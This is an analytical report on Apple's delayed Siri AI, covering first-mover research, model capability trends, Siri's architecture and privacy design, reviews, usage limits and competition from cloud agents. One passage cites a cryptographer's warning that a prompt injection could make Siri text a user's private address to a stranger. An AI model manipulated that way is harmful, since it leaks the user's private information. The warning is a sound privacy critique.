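UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2016 study of European mobile networks. The study found that the pioneers of 2G phone service had larger market shares and higher profits than their rivals, but lost both advantages when 3G arrived.

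Lieberman now thinks that pioneers do badly on balance. He told the magazine that giant companies should probably aim to be fast followers, entering soon after a pioneer has paid to create the market. He thought being a late follower was probably not a good goal. Google released its own chatbot within about four months of ChatGPT. Apple released its first generative features after almost two years and Siri AI after almost four. Four years is less than the average gap Golder and Tellis found for postwar early leaders, but AI changes much faster than most of the products they studied. By Lieberman's advice, Apple was right to let someone else go first but probably waited too long.

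### How AI assistants compare

None of this research covers AI assistants, so applying it to them is partly guesswork. The most important condition is the speed of change, which is very high for both the technology and the number of users. That makes OpenAI's early lead less secure and gives Apple a better chance than it would have in a slow market, but it can also make a late start very damaging.

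Switching assistants is easy at first, because someone can install a second chatbot in a minute and use both. It gets harder as an assistant stores more personal history. A person who has spent two years telling ChatGPT about their job and family would have to explain it all again elsewhere. This gives an early entrant an advantage that grows with time.

However, many iPhones hold ten years of messages, photos and appointments, so Apple's products began accumulating personal history long before OpenAI's did. That history can help an assistant find a flight number, while ChatGPT's history can help it remember how someone likes their essays edited. But Apple's history helps only if Siri can use it well, and no public version of Siri could until September 2026.

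Companies also learn from how people use their products. Every day OpenAI can see where ChatGPT disappoints people and use some of that information to improve it. Apple had far less to learn from while its assistant was unreleased. Its promise not to train models on personal data may win customers, but it still limits what Apple can learn and may slow its progress.

Apple benefits from a lower cost of entry. Lieberman and Montgomery cited a 1981 study in which imitators could copy a patented invention for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer. If the reported price of Google's model is right, Apple paid a much smaller fraction than that. It could also hire people who had learned the work at other companies.

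Network effects seem weak for chatbots, since a chatbot does not become much more useful to one person when a friend starts using it. They matter more for apps, where Apple starts with the larger network despite entering late. Siri can do more as developers add app intents, and developers have a good reason to add them if hundreds of millions of iPhone owners might use them.

Brand may be OpenAI's strongest asset. Lieberman and Montgomery suggested that a place in customers' minds could be the most valuable thing a pioneer gains before competitors arrive. Many people say "ChatGPT" when they mean any chatbot. Apple has a different advantage, because it controls which assistant the iPhone's side button opens.

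These conditions make it quite possible for a late entrant to succeed in AI assistants, and Apple is better placed than most, though they do not make lateness itself a likely reason for success.

### What a two-year lag is worth

The report that some Apple employees thought the company was two years behind is hard to interpret without knowing how much AI improves in two years. One way to estimate this is to track the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

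At that pace, two years is about 6.7 doublings, or a roughly 100-fold increase. If the leading company's model could handle a task that takes a person 20 hours, the model of a company two years behind could handle one that takes 12 minutes.

The pace was slower in earlier years. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated earlier doubling times from METR's results. The table shows what a two-year lag would mean at each pace, and the difference is large.

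| Period | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.5 | 11 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 | 15 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 5.4 | 42 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 6.7 | 100 times |

The employees' estimate dates from October 2024, so a factor of 11 to 15 is fairer to Apple than a factor of 100. But because progress sped up, a company that stayed exactly two years behind from 2024 to 2026 would have fallen much further behind in what its models could do.

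All of these figures are rough. Ajeya Cotra of METR explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that recent estimates are much noisier than those from 2025. METR put the task length for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a bigger difference than two years of progress would make at the long-run pace. METR has since added longer tasks to its tests.

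The measure may also exaggerate progress in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared projections based on METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times the length found at Google. Models also do worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

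The difficulty for a phone assistant is usually reliability rather than the length of the task. Finding a flight number in an email takes a person a minute or less, but Siri has to do it correctly almost every time. A test that a model passes by succeeding half the time is a poor measure of that reliability. In 2025, Apple postponed Siri's personal features, which already worked at least two-thirds of the time, because they were not reliable enough.

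Finally, a company can reduce its lag by buying a current model. Once Apple could use Google's models, Siri didn't have to be two years behind even if Apple's own models were. If Google sells Apple its latest model and Apple needs six months to build it into Siri, Siri would be six months behind. That is 1.7 doublings at the current pace, or a factor of about three instead of 100. But Apple cannot buy the rest of the work, such as getting thousands of apps to respond correctly.

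## Is the Siri that arrived in 2026 the best?

Cook's defence depends on Siri AI. The standard he set in 2024 was what is best for the customer. By that standard, Siri AI is probably the best assistant for everyday requests on a recent iPhone outside the European Union and China, mainly because no other assistant has the same access to the phone. But Apple's models are well behind the best ones, and there seems to be no published test of how often Siri AI gets personal requests right.

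Siri AI can answer questions from the web, hold a conversation, search a user's messages, emails and photos, and carry out tasks in apps. It also has an app that saves past conversations and syncs them to the user's other devices. In the Camera app, users can ask about what is in front of them, such as how nutritious a meal is. Siri AI can also draft emails in the style the user normally uses with the recipient, so a message to a manager might be short bullet points.

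### One request, step by step

Viticci, in *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027*, quotes an example from an Apple help page. A user asks Siri to text Mark the address of Annika's party and tell him when they need to leave home to arrive on time. The old Siri could send a text, but the user had to supply the address and work out when to leave.

Apple has described the parts of the system but not the exact path of this request, so the order here is partly inference:

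1. The phone turns the user's speech into text.
2. Software that Apple calls the system orchestrator works out which tools the request needs. One is the Spotlight index, a catalogue of the user's content, which can find the message where Annika gave the address. This search happens entirely on the phone.
3. Apple classes this as an "advanced request", a kind that relies on a server. The phone encrypts the request, along with the information needed to answer it, and sends it to Private Cloud Compute.
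4. A model on the server plans the answer. If the party starts at 7:00 and the drive takes 35 minutes, Mark should leave by 6:25.
5. The phone carries out the plan, using Maps for the journey and Messages for the text.

If the user knows the address and dictates it, Apple treats the text to Mark as an everyday request. Siri can still send it after the user reaches the daily limit on advanced requests.

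The server in the third step may belong to Apple or to Google, depending on the model. Apple has five:

| Model | Where it runs | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General language tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On more powerful devices | Expressive voices and better dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's chips in Private Cloud Compute | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's chips in Private Cloud Compute | Making and editing images |
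| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

The party request needs several tools in turn, so it may well go to Cloud Pro and therefore to a Google data centre. Apple has not said which model would handle it.

Core Advanced is the most unusual of the five. It has 20 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, which is too many for a phone's working memory. If each took up half a byte, the model would need 10 gigabytes, which is most of the memory in the 12-gigabyte Macs and iPads on which Apple offers it. Apple therefore keeps the model in the device's storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that suit the request, or 0.5 to 2 gigabytes in this example. Many large models select parameters again for each word or part of a word. A phone's storage is too slow for that, so Core Advanced selects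 them at the start of a request and updates the selection only occasionally.

### How much of Siri AI comes from Google

All five models carry Apple's name, but Apple describes them as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Apple trained them on TPUs, chips that Google designs, and used technology from Google's Gemini models. The five share a starting point, which Apple does not identify.

Outside accounts are more specific but less certain. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple's models are distilled from unspecified Gemini models, which means they were trained to imitate those models' answers. MacStories described them as Apple's own, refined with data from Google's models, and guessed that Cloud Pro was based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and AFM 3 Cloud on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

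Flash is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models. If the guess is right, it helps explain why Siri AI can trail the best chatbots even with Google's help. Apple needed models that could answer a huge number of people quickly and affordably, and such models are rarely a company's most capable.

### What Apple and Google can see

Apple's privacy promise for Private Cloud Compute is harder to keep in Google's data centres, because a company that runs a server can usually find ways to see the data on it.

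Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the system is supposed to prevent this. The Nvidia and Intel chips process data in a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Apple controls the software, and its devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running a version Apple has approved. For parts that could leak data if tampered with, security systems from at least two independent suppliers must back up that proof. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware in the system, which makes it harder for anyone to slip in an altered machine.

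Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two Google engineers, wrote that the platform meets Apple's goals for security and privacy, and NVIDIA presents its chips as a safeguard. All three companies have an interest in saying so. Apple's promise to give outside researchers access to working servers as well as the software is a better reason to believe them. In June, though, Apple said the Google servers would reach the full set of protections only gradually during the summer's test period, so people who tried the early versions may have had less protection than Apple's general description suggests.

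In *The future of Siri*, posted the day after Apple's announcement, the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed most of the plan but argued that private processing is not enough to protect privacy (Green, 2026). In the party example, Private Cloud Compute protects the address while the model is working, but cannot do so after Siri sends it to someone. If a prompt injection attack made Siri text the address to a stranger, the user would lose private information even though every server had worked as designed.

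### The Siri of 2024 and the Siri of 2026

MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* (2026) concluded from the test version that Apple had delivered what it promised in June 2024 and added more. The main features support this, although some of the terms changed.

| Promised in June 2024 | What Apple released in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Typed requests and follow-up questions | Delivered earlier, now extended to long conversations |
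| Finding things in messages, mail and photos | Delivered; other companies' apps must add support |
| Using what is on the screen | Delivered, and extended to the camera's view |
| Carrying out tasks across apps | Delivered, for actions that apps make available |
| Tracking a relative's flight | Siri can search mail and the web, but Apple's 2026 announcement does not repeat this example |
| Private servers that use Apple's own chips | Changed; some requests now run on Nvidia chips at Google |
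| AI features at no extra charge | Changing; Apple plans a daily limit, with more use for paying subscribers |

Apple appears not to have dropped any of the main features. Siri AI also works on the phones Apple had advertised it for, the iPhone 15 Pro models and every iPhone 16, so an American who bought an iPhone 16 for the new Siri did eventually get it.

The newest on-device model needs more recent hardware. When Apple announced it, the only iPhones that could run it were the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models, so the standard iPhone 17 did not get the expressive voices or the best dictation. Apple had not promised those features in 2024. Siri AI also works on Macs and iPads with an M1 chip or later, the Vision Pro and recent Apple Watches.

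Apple said in June that it would release Siri AI as a "beta", meaning it was still being tested. The label is odd because Apple's reason for being late was that it preferred to finish things first. It is also a sensible warning, since people should check what an assistant has done before relying on it.

### Reviews since the release

On the July 2026 earnings call, Cook said early feedback on Siri AI had been overwhelmingly positive. He was talking about test versions of his own company's product, so his comment is a poor substitute for reviews of the finished one.

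Viticci, who had used the test versions all summer, wrote the most detailed review of the release, *iOS and iPadOS 27*. He called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air" but its models "subpar compared to the competition". He could not see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple knowledge questions, and wrote that Apple's models were "vastly behind" the frontier on benchmarks. In November he called them "quite bad" next to frontier models.

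Viticci is a demanding judge, because his work revolves around AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. He admitted that this made it hard to appreciate Siri AI at first. In a July column on MacStories, he compared it with Fable and Sol, models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most people who ask a phone for a hotel confirmation number don't need models like those.

Viticci praised the product around the models. Siri AI comes with the phone, uses personal context about its owner, and can act in the apps people already use. He wrote that no other company could match this combination. That is true on an iPhone, but Google can offer the same three things on Android.

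*Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that the journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests after the release and was impressed. Christoffel found the list useful because, after years of disappointment, he had learned to ask Siri for little more than timers, reminders, music and messages. The list is good evidence of Siri's range, but it cannot show whether Gemini or ChatGPT would have handled the same requests better.

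A proper comparison would give Siri AI and its current rivals the same requests and score the answers. No one seems to have published such a test since the September release, so the best available comparisons are informal, and many date from the summer.

### What the earlier tests add

Testers agreed most strongly that Siri AI was much better than the old Siri. Techlicious compared the two for a couple of weeks. In one test, the reviewer asked the new Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, asked what other alarms there were around that time, and then told it to turn "those" on as well. It turned on the 7:33 and 7:36 alarms. The reviewer called the new Siri a clear step up, though a couple of the headline features still disappointed.

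Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* tried the requests from the original Siri demonstration. The old Siri had always stumbled when the writer asked for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office", but the new one handled the request flawlessly. A tester at Cult of Mac repeated Apple's three biggest demonstrations from June 2026 using personal data, and nearly all the attempts worked as well as Apple's had. This independent test is useful because nobody outside Apple could try the personal features in 2024.

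Comparisons with rivals were fewer but surprisingly favourable. Bhutani (2026), writing for Android Authority, a site about Google's phone software, was "really impressed" in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, though he called Siri AI imperfect and only "off to a solid start". TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* concluded that Apple understood what most people want from AI. In TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone*, Siri did better than the writer expected at five jobs that normally went to ChatGPT's voice mode. *The New Siri AI* found it good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday use, partly because it was quicker to open, but found its dictation still a bit behind. The verdict in Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* was "practical but plain".

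These reports are consistent, and most come from people who use such products all the time, but they are based on a small number of requests. The version that Apple held back in 2025 worked two-thirds to 80% of the time. If each request succeeded independently, that version would have handled three in a row 30% to 51% of the time, and five in a row 13% to 33% of the time. A reviewer who tried only a handful of requests could easily have been impressed by it.

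Apple's own staff also graded the models' answers, but they compared the new models only with other Apple models. They preferred the new server model, AFM 3 Cloud, on 64.7% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. For the smaller on-device model, the split was 45.6% to 23.3% in favour of the new version. Apple's models have clearly improved, especially on the server, but they could still be far behind those of its rivals.

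### Daily limits

Apple plans to limit use of the part of Siri AI that improved most. In June, Apple gave image generation as the main example of a feature with a daily limit, according to MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026). iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) reported that by September, Apple's documentation explicitly included Siri AI among the features to be limited. Apple said then that the limits would come "in the future" and that people could pay for more usage.

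The system appeared in a test version of iOS 27.3 on 16 November. Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) explained that each device gets a free allowance for features that run on servers, and that Apple had not said how large it was. Apple calls the Siri allowance "generous".

Unofficial reports about daily usage limits suggest that it is not. *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3* (Levytam, 2026) reported that a source called Pdfu had found a base allowance of 20 "tokens" per device in the test software. *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026) described this as a fall from 320 requests a day to 20. However, 20 tokens may not equal 20 requests, since a complicated request could use more than one token. Apple could also change the allowance before release.

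Paying for iCloud+ storage raises the limit. The multipliers and American prices in the table come from IT之家's *苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of a MacRumors report. The last column assumes that the base limit is 20 requests.

| iCloud+ plan | Monthly price | Maximum increase | Requests per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200GB | $2.99 | 2 times | 40 |
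| 2TB | $9.99 | 5 times | 100 |
| 6TB | $29.99 | 10 times | 200 |
| 12TB | $59.99 | 20 times | 400 |

On these figures, only the $59.99 plan would restore the 320 requests that people reportedly had for free. The cheapest plan, with 50GB, adds no requests. Unused requests do not carry over to the next day, and members of a family plan share the extra requests first come, first served.

Twenty advanced requests would be plenty for someone who occasionally asks about a flight or a party. If each follow-up question counted, twenty would not be enough for someone who used Siri AI as a chatbot. The limit also applies to the requests that best fit Cook's idea of what is best for the customer, because Apple counts requests that combine personal information from several places as advanced. Timers and simple texts, which the old Siri could already handle, stay unlimited.

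### Europe and China

Apple left two of its largest markets out of the launch, as The Keyword pointed out. In the EU, Siri AI is available on the Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro but not on the iPhone or iPad. According to Apple's statement in Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates*, European users of those devices would miss features including the Siri app, the new writing tools and the Siri mode in the camera.

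Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors fair access. The European Commission has applied the law to the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems but not to the Mac's. In June, Apple said that regulators had rejected every proposal it made, and it gave no date for a launch (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, held a video call on 30 June, but the launch was still blocked afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*).

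The Commission disputes Apple's version. Lefebvre (2026) writes in *Siri AI en Europe* that a page of questions and answers the Commission had published by August told "a rather different story" (translated from French). The two sides probably disagree about the terms on which rival assistants should get access to the iPhone. The law allows Apple to improve Siri, but Apple may think that giving competitors similar access would put private data at risk. Each side can therefore blame the other for keeping Siri AI from Europeans.

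Apple said in June that Siri AI would not be available in China while the company dealt with regulatory requirements, and Cook said in July that more work was needed.

In mid-November, Apple's list of its latest news included the 14 September release and a 26 October expansion to more languages, but no launch on European iPhones or in China. Siri AI was therefore probably still unavailable there in early December. Whoever is to blame, it cannot be the best assistant on those customers' phones.

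### Where Siri AI leads and where it trails

Siri AI leads most clearly on requests that depend on what is already on an iPhone. ChatGPT may reason better, but as an ordinary app it cannot search the owner's text messages or act freely in other apps. Siri's lead here benefits customers, but it comes partly from Apple's control of the phone and would shrink if regulators made Apple share that access. Apple's privacy protections, as described, are also unusually strong, and outsiders can check at least some of them.

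For simple questions, Siri AI seems about as useful as a good chatbot, and it is easier to reach. It trails in difficult reasoning, long tasks and other work that needs a frontier model, though Cook never promised to lead there.

It is still unclear whether Siri is better than Gemini on an Android phone. Google has better models and similar access to the phone, and the favourable reviews of Siri AI were too short to settle this. A good test would put the same invented person's messages, emails and appointments on both phones and make several hundred requests. It would count wrong answers separately from failures to answer, because a wrong flight time does more harm than no answer. With 400 requests and a success rate of 90%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

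Apple almost certainly has such figures for Siri AI, since it used a success rate to decide that the 2025 version was not ready. The rate for the version it released in September is not public.

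## Will makers of models or makers of devices hold the power?

Siri AI will change with every update, so its quality in late 2026 is not enough to judge whether Cook was right to leave the most expensive work on models to other companies. Axios argued on the day Ternus took over that the verdict will depend on where the value in AI ends up. If models become a commodity, Cook could look like a genius for not investing as heavily as Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. If an AI company turns its work into a successful hardware platform, people could blame Cook for not using Apple's money to secure a stronger position.

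Both could happen. Cheap, plentiful models would help Apple, but they would also help anyone who wanted to build a rival to the iPhone. There are really four possible outcomes:

| | No rival device succeeds | A rival device succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models become commodities | Apple buys models cheaply and keeps its customers | Apple saves money on models but loses customers anyway |
| A few companies keep a clear lead | Apple keeps its customers but pays more for models, or gets weaker ones | Apple loses customers to a company whose models it cannot match |

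### The case that models are becoming a commodity

Several companies make models strong enough to run an assistant. Google supplies Apple, while OpenAI and Meta run personal agents on their own models and Anthropic makes Claude. Apple discussed using OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in Siri before it settled on Google's, so it had at least three candidates and could bargain.

The price of a given level of ability has also fallen quickly. Companies usually charge for models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of about 280-fold. An assistant that handled 100 million requests a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would have cost $4 million a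 day at the old price, which a company that started late never had to pay, and $14,000 a day at the new one.

Open-weight models also limit what suppliers can charge. Their makers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If Google charged too much, Apple could run an open-weight model in its own data centres. Some of its customers already do something similar. Cook said people were running "frontier-class models" on linked Mac Studios, and these are presumably open-weight. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, though, and Apple might not want to justify to American politicians using one to process its customers' email.

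All this suits Apple because most requests to a phone assistant are easy. Finding a hotel confirmation number will need no more intelligence in 2028 than it does now, and the price of that much intelligence will probably keep falling.

### The case that the best models will stay scarce

By the time GPT-3.5's abilities cost seven cents, few people wanted them. If customers come to expect whatever the newest models can do, Apple has to keep buying new models and gains little when the price of old ones collapses.

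AI now improves faster than it did in 2024, so an open-weight model a few months behind the leader is a poorer substitute for it than it would have been then.

AI companies don't sell their strongest models straight away. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. The wait does little harm to most buyers, but it could harm Apple, because a company that makes both a model and an assistant can give its own assistant the new model first.

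An agent that works on a task for an hour reads and writes far more text than an assistant that looks up a flight, so the cost per customer can rise even as the price per token falls. Apple's planned daily limits suggest that it is already worried about the cost of Siri AI's harder requests.

The evidence suggests that models good enough for everyday requests are close to being a commodity, while the strongest models are not. Apple's position is therefore comfortable as long as people mostly use their phones for everyday requests.

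### Apple's dependence on Google

Google has paid Apple for many years to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser. *苹果AI战略* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, compares those payments with the new payments for Gemini. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, or 36% of the net advertising revenue from searches in Safari. In 2020, the payments equalled 17.5% of Apple's operating profit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft would have been willing to lose money for years to take Google's place.

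Apple now pays Google for AI, but the writer overstated the change in concluding that the flow of money had begun to reverse. Google used to pay Apple for customers, and in September 2025 a federal judge allowed it to keep paying for default placement, though not for exclusive placement. If the search payment is still near its 2022 level, Google pays Apple about twenty times as much as Apple reportedly pays for Gemini. Access to iPhone owners has been worth far more than a model, which is probably the best evidence that the makers of devices hold the power.

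But that evidence is about search, whose value AI may be eroding. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that searches in Safari had fallen the previous month for the first time, partly because people were turning to tools such as ChatGPT. Huxiu's writer found this especially credible because Apple was the last company that would want it to be true. But Cue had a motive to say it, because he was testifying in the case that threatened Google's payments. Evidence that Google faced new competition made it easier to argue that the court should leave the payments alone. Google responded that searches were still growing overall, including those from Apple's devices.

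Siri AI could make the problem worse for Apple, because Apple earns no search revenue from a question that Siri answers. At a 36% share, a payment of $20 billion implies about $56 billion of advertising revenue. If assistants took away a tenth of that revenue, Apple would lose $2 billion a year, twice the reported price of Gemini. The loss would probably be smaller, because advertisers pay most for searches by people who want to buy something, and those searches may move to assistants more slowly.

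Google supplies Apple but also competes with it, through Android and the Gemini app on the iPhone. Improvements to Siri AI give iPhone owners less reason to open that app or consider an Android phone. But if Google refused to supply Apple, Apple could turn to OpenAI, which would give Google's main rival in chatbots a central place on the iPhone.

So Google has good reasons to sell Apple a good model, but few to sell it the best one as soon as it is ready. Siri may always run on a slightly older or smaller model than Google's own assistant does. That is a more realistic danger than a sudden cut-off, which seems unlikely. Apple's need for models that are cheap to run would lead to the same result, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google was holding anything back.

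Huxiu also said Apple was trying to avoid IBM's mistake. IBM built its 1981 personal computer around an operating system from Microsoft and a processor from Intel. Both could also sell to other manufacturers, so competitors soon made computers that ran the same programs, and most of the profit went to Microsoft and Intel. Apple is in a much better position than IBM was because it owns the operating system. Developers write apps for iOS, not for Gemini, so a competitor cannot copy the iPhone by signing its own contract with Google.

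### Could Apple change supplier?

Apple and Google have not published their contract, so outsiders don't know whether Apple can leave early, or whether it could keep using the models it has already trained with Gemini's help. If Apple had to delete those models, it would need a replacement on the day the contract ended, whereas keeping them would let it leave Google gradually.

Apple has kept most of Siri AI, including the search index and the app intents, separate from the model. Its Foundation Models framework also gives developers a standard way to use a language model in their apps. As Huxiu's writer pointed out, this makes the models replaceable, since Apple can change the model behind the framework without asking developers to rewrite anything.

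Switching models would still take a lot of work, because a new model would make different mistakes. If the old model chose the right action in an app 99% of the time and the new one 97%, errors would triple, although both might score equally well on a general test. Apple would have to find and fix such problems across thousands of apps, which would probably take months.

Apple can also use other companies' models in a less demanding way, by letting people choose a chatbot themselves. Before the June 2026 conference, Thurrott's *Now Apple Plans to Open Up Siri to Third-Party AI* relayed a report by Gurman that chatbot makers would be able to connect their products to Siri through a feature called Extensions. The article suggested that Apple's motive was to collect fees on subscriptions. But a chatbot connected this way would not replace the Google-based models that run Siri itself.

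OpenAI's experience suggests that a place in Siri may not be worth much. Apple began offering ChatGPT through Siri in 2024 but did not let it see emails or other personal information. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026) cited reports that customers rarely used the feature and that Apple's restrictions had disappointed OpenAI. Although ChatGPT was the best-known chatbot and reached an enormous number of devices through Siri, OpenAI gained little because Apple decided what ChatGPT could do there.

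Apple is also working on its own models. Gurman reported in November 2025 that Apple regarded Gemini as a temporary solution and was developing a model with a trillion parameters, which it hoped to have ready in 2026. Huxiu's article puts the custom Gemini model that Apple was about to buy at 1.2 trillion parameters, so the two would be similar in size, though not necessarily in quality. The models Apple released in September 2026 still relied on Google.

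### How agents could make the iPhone matter less

Agents could threaten the iPhone even if Apple's supply of models is secure. Within three weeks of each other in September 2026, Meta and OpenAI released personal agents that work without the user's attention. People talk to Meta's agent, Muse, in something like a text thread, and it is meant to take more initiative and work for longer than a chatbot, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, use the GPT-6 Astra model and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026).

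Both run on a computer in their maker's data centre and use a web browser there. To book a hotel for a wedding on an iPhone, someone might open a travel app to compare rooms, Maps to check the distance to the church, Mail to find the date, and a banking app to see what they can afford. With a cloud agent, they send one message. The agent finds the date in their email account, compares hotels in its own browser, asks them to approve a room and books it. Because this work happens in the data centre, the phone only has to carry the messages, which any phone can do.

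Ben Thompson, who writes about technology strategy, argued in *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation* (2026) that agents are the "ultimate Aggregators". Thompson uses "aggregator" to mean a company that wins so many customers that suppliers must accept its terms to reach them, as websites do with Google's search engine. He thinks people only ever used apps to get things done, and that supplying the agent that does those things for them is the biggest prize in technology. If he is right, the App Store, where Apple has been the aggregator, becomes one supplier among many.

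Thompson had taken the other side in an earlier version of this argument. In 2013 Facebook released Home, software that covered an Android phone's home screen with friends' photos and messages, and Mark Zuckerberg said that people, not apps, were the centre of the world. Thompson counted 151 apps on his own phone. They did 80 different jobs, only four of which were about people. He argued that Facebook Home made the other jobs harder. It soon failed. He now has 689 apps and seldom opens most of them. An agent does the jobs itself, so his objection to Facebook Home does not apply to it.

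The developer dsiacci argued in *Agents won't kill apps... on a phone, they can't act without them* (2026) that an agent on a phone has to act through apps. The article appeared on the blog of GoodBarber, which sells tools for making apps. The argument fairly describes Siri AI, but not Muse or Dots when they work in a browser, where they can use the websites that most hotels, airlines and shops have. The dispute is largely about where agents will run, because agents on the phone need apps and Apple's permission, while those in the cloud often need neither.

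But cloud agents cannot easily reach everything. People may hesitate to give Meta their passwords, and Siri still has easier access to material on the phone. The wedding guest's cloud agent can read their email, but if the hotel's address came in a text message, only Siri could look it up without help.

Siri AI is not yet a real competitor for long tasks such as a hotel search. MacRumors (2026) wrote in November that it was "still not nearly as advanced" as Dots and Muse, and reported Gurman's claim that Apple might make it "more like an agent" as early as 2027. A developer asked Apple in *App Intents* how Siri would combine several actions to fulfil one request, and how an app should handle an action that takes minutes to finish.

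Agents could weaken people's reasons to stay with the iPhone, a larger loss for Apple than App Store commissions. Someone whose history is with an agent rather than on the iPhone can buy a different phone, sign in and carry on as before. Apple's commissions apply to digital goods such as games and subscriptions, so it takes none on hotel rooms.

Gurman took the argument furthest. In a passage that *I'll Eat My HomeView* (Hackett, 2026) reproduced on 6 December, he predicted that agents would soon be good enough to displace many touch-based apps, and called the grid of icons a relic. He made exceptions for video, games, photography and anything else that people need to see, which together cover a large part of what people do with their phones. Hackett doubts that most people will think of the iPhone as a relic in five years, and he is probably right.

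### The devices that exist and the ones that don't

Most discussion of rivals to the iPhone is about products that are not on sale. The table separates what companies have confirmed from what reporters and analysts have claimed.

| Device | Confirmed | Reported only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's Muse Charm | On sale since 1 December 2026 for $299 | |
| OpenAI's first device | Will not reach customers before the end of February 2027 | A portable speaker with no screen, a camera and parts that move |
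| OpenAI's phone | Nothing as of July 2026 | Mass production in the first half of 2027 |

The Muse Charm is a pocket-sized device for giving instructions to Meta's agent and taking notes. Meta advertises it as having "No apps to open". Bell (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* that it comes with a year of free mobile service and that customers have to ask their agent to buy one. The mobile service matters because it lets the Charm work without an iPhone nearby. Gurman, who had tried the Charm, cited it as a reason for his prediction about apps. It hasn't been on sale long enough for anyone to know whether people will want it.

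In 2025 OpenAI paid $6.5 billion for a start-up founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer. It had hoped to ship its first device before the end of 2026. *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (MacRumors, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved the date to 2027 in a court filing, which also said it had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials. OpenAI is therefore late with a device, as Apple was with AI. According to Bloomberg's sources, the device is a home speaker that talks like a person, reads its owner's email and moves by itself so that it seems alive. Reports in July put the price at $200 to $300. In August, *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (TechSpot, 2026) put it above $300 and described the speaker as doughnut-shaped.

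A speaker that stays in the house does not replace a phone, so Wallace compared OpenAI's speaker with Amazon's assistant in *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater* (2026). A good model also does not guarantee a good device. In *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled the AI pin that the start-up Humane began selling in 2024 as an alternative to the smartphone. The pin was slow and it overheated, and HP discontinued it after buying the company for $116 million. Google's new Gemini speaker uses a strong model, but reviewers complained that it ignored some questions.

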